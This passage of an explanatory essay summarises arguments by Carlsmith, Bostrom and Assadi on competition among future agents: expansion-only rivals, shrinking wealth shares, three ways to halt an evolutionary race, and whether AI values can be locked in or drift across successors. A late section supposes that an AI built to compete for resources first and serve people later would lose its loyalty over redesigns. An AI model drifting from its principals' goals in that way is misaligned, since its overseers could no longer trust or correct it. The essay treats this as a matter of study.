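A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that bad agents can have handicaps too, such as rules they refuse to break or vulnerable followers to protect. Carlsmith agreed that his method was slightly unfair, because he could pick whichever rival would do best against good values, and real competition might never produce that rival. He also said that there is no single ranking of competitiveness because it depends on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

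### Rivals who want only to expand

Carlsmith worries most about rivals that value expansion for its own sake. He compares them to locusts, though he later regretted the comparison as insulting. On reaching a new galaxy, such an agent might burn all of it to travel 1 percent faster to the next. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even paper clips, would consider this a terrible waste. It also couldn't negotiate a slower pace with the expanders, because slowing down would mean giving up what they want. The expanders resemble the descendants Hanson predicts, who directly value having descendants.

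How much the expanders could take depends partly on whether attack or defense is easier in space. In the online discussion, one reader estimated about an 80 percent chance that defense is easier. Distances in space are so great that whoever reaches a region first might be able to hold it with a small part of the region's resources. On that reader's estimate, doing nothing about the expanders would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. But the reader conceded that the most efficient structures might be easy targets, in which case defense would take far more resources.

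Carlsmith also doubts that a world of expanders would be worthless. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would keep learning. They would be conscious if any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. Their strategies might keep evolving, which would give their world more variety than a universe of paper clips. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. Expanders would probably cooperate where it helped them, so honest dealing might do reasonably well, but they would have no reason to be kind to the weak.

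Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature today, which some admire and others find horrifying. He still thinks such a world could easily be very bad, and concludes that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, at least to restrain agents like these.

### Losing share without losing wealth

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". In the usual sense, the losers' resources pass to their rivals until the losers die out. In the other, the losers survive and may even get richer, but they own an ever smaller share of total resources.

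An altruist who gives away 1 percent of its wealth each year loses share to a neighbor who gives nothing, even as its own wealth grows. If both start with the same amount, and the altruist's wealth grows by 4 percent a year and the neighbor's by 5, the altruist is about 50 times richer after a century, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 28 percent. Its share is 13 percent after two centuries and less than 1 percent after five.

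This may not matter if the altruist's aims have a fixed cost. If an animal sanctuary costs the same to run as before, the altruist can run 50 times as many after a century. But sanctuaries need land, and the supply of land may not grow. If both owners spent their whole fortunes bidding for the same land, the altruist would get half of it at the start and 28 percent a century later.

Bostrom would count the falling share as a disaster in the cases he fears, because the faster growers would use up resources that others could have put to better use. But he cares about the total amount that good agents own, so he doesn't think they should always try to maximize their share. For example, robots that owned property but felt nothing could be good for everyone else if they made the whole economy richer.

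A shrinking share becomes dangerous if the law stops protecting property. The table shows how long the altruist would stay safe if its neighbor attacked as soon as it was strong enough to win.

| Resources an attacker needs, compared with the defender's | Years until the neighbor has them |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 42 |
| 3 times as much | 115 |
| 10 times as much | 241 |

Better defenses only postpone the danger if the neighbor keeps growing faster. The altruist could keep up by giving nothing away, but then competition would have ended its generosity even though no one attacked it.

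### Three ways to stop the race

Assadi asks what could stop competition from deciding the future. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes it in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Gradually, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming.

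Assadi thinks that any one of three conditions could in principle prevent such a future:

- a world government, which could ban harmful practices that give an advantage
- strong multilateral coordination, in which independent powers agree to avoid those practices
- a strong defensive advantage, which would let each group ignore its rivals

A world government could treat the altruist and its neighbor alike, for example by taxing both to pay for sanctuaries. But like any singleton, it could also become a tyranny. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would see no better way of life elsewhere. Stagnation might even help them stay in power, because forbidding all change is simpler than working out which changes are dangerous. Carlsmith compares the urge to stop dangerous rivals early to Cronus,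 who in Greek myth ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

Groups can coordinate without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licenses and divided the fishing area into numbered places. They drew lots for the places and moved one place over each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots, and they enforced the rules themselves. Countries might similarly enforce a treaty by depositing large sums that they would lose if they broke it.

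Such agreements put less power in one place, but they are easier to break, and a powerful agent that stays outside can defeat their purpose. Assadi notes that people may have less reason to fight as they get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them. But this is a fact about human psychology, and an agent that wants only to expand would never have enough. Agreements can also shut out newcomers. Carlsmith mentions guilds and monopolies, which do worse work and keep better competitors out.

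If defense were easier than attack, agents with better values could keep their share of power without any agreement. The most isolated hunter-gatherers, perhaps including those of the Andaman Islands, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will leave groups of galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Good agents would first have to survive until they were safe, perhaps by competing ruthlessly and giving up much of what they wanted. Strong defenses would also protect cruel rulers, and nobody outside could rescue their victims.

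Assadi uses the three conditions to work out a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable when all three fail, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gives each condition an even chance must put the probability at 12.5 percent or more. To get it below 1 percent, they would have to be almost 80 percent confident in each condition. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The calculation also sets aside the chance that humans die out first.

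### Could good values be locked in?

If AI agents could keep the same values forever, good agents might need to reach safety only once. Assadi gives several reasons to think they could. Software doesn't age or die, so a new generation need not replace the old one. Error correction can preserve complicated information almost perfectly, and if an agent's goals drifted, its operators could restore an earlier version. Bostrom adds that designers could encrypt a machine's control system so that almost any random change would break the machine instead of producing a new variety.

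Others expect competition to keep shaping values. To stay competitive, an agent needs successors that are more capable than itself, not just identical copies, but it may be very hard to prove that a mind with a new design wants the same things. Agents that don't care what their successors want can adopt new designs sooner.

As a variation on the example of the two owners, suppose two lineages start with equal wealth. The strict lineage checks every successor, never drifts, and grows by 4 percent a year. The careless lineage skips the checks and grows by 5 percent, but each year 2 percent of the members who still hold their original values lose them.

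| Who owns the wealth after a century | Share |
|---|---|
| Strict lineage, all with original values | 27.7 percent |
| Careless lineage, members with original values | 9.6 percent |
| Careless lineage, members with changed values | 62.7 percent |

The strict lineage preserves its values far better than the careless one, but agents with values that neither lineage started with hold most of the wealth. If drift affected less than about 1 percent of members a year, even an agent that cared only about its original values would do better to skip the checks.

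If values and competition remain linked in this way, humans can't safely build an AI that competes for resources first and serves people later, because its loyalty would have to survive a very long series of redesigns. A fanatical AI, such as one devoted to paper clips, would have the same difficulty making sure that each successor kept its goal, so a universe permanently full of paper clips would become less likely.

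Permanent values seem most feasible for agents that can safely redesign themselves slowly or not at all. Agents with dangerous rivals can't, so they would probably need one of Assadi's three conditions before they could lock in their values. As with merging, they would then preserve whatever values they had at that point, including any moral mistakes they hadn't yet noticed. Carlsmith wants to let values improve through reflection while preventing competition from eroding them, but whoever enforced that rule would have to distinguish the two kinds of change.
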